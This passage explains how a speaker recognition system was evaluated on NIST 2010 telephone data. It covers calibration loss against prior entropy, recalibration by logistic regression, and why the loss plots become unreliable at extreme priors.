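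Ramos and colleagues tested a speaker recognition system on telephone calls between women in NIST's 2010 data, with 3,704 same-speaker comparisons and 233,077 different-speaker ones. Without correction, the system's loss was higher than the prior entropy for priors below about 0.15, so users with those priors would have done better to ignore it. They then corrected its likelihood ratios with logistic regression, using data from 2008. This didn't change the order of the scores, but it made the system informative over the whole range of priors they plotted.

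At a prior of 0.6, the corrected system had a loss of about 0.13 bits, compared with a prior entropy of 0.97 bits. The best increasing correction would have lowered the loss to about 0.07 bits. Ramos and colleagues attribute the remaining calibration loss to differences between the 2008 and 2010 recordings.

The plots are less reliable at extreme priors, where a decision depends on very rare errors. Brümmer recommends George Doddington's rule of thumb that a test needs at least 30 misses and 30 false alarms. With 3,704 same-speaker comparisons, an evaluator can expect 30 misses only if the miss rate is at least 0.8 percent. Labelling errors add to the problem, since a few mislabelled recordings can outnumber the system's real mistakes. Brümmer therefore limits his own plots to priors between about 0.7 and 99.3 percent.
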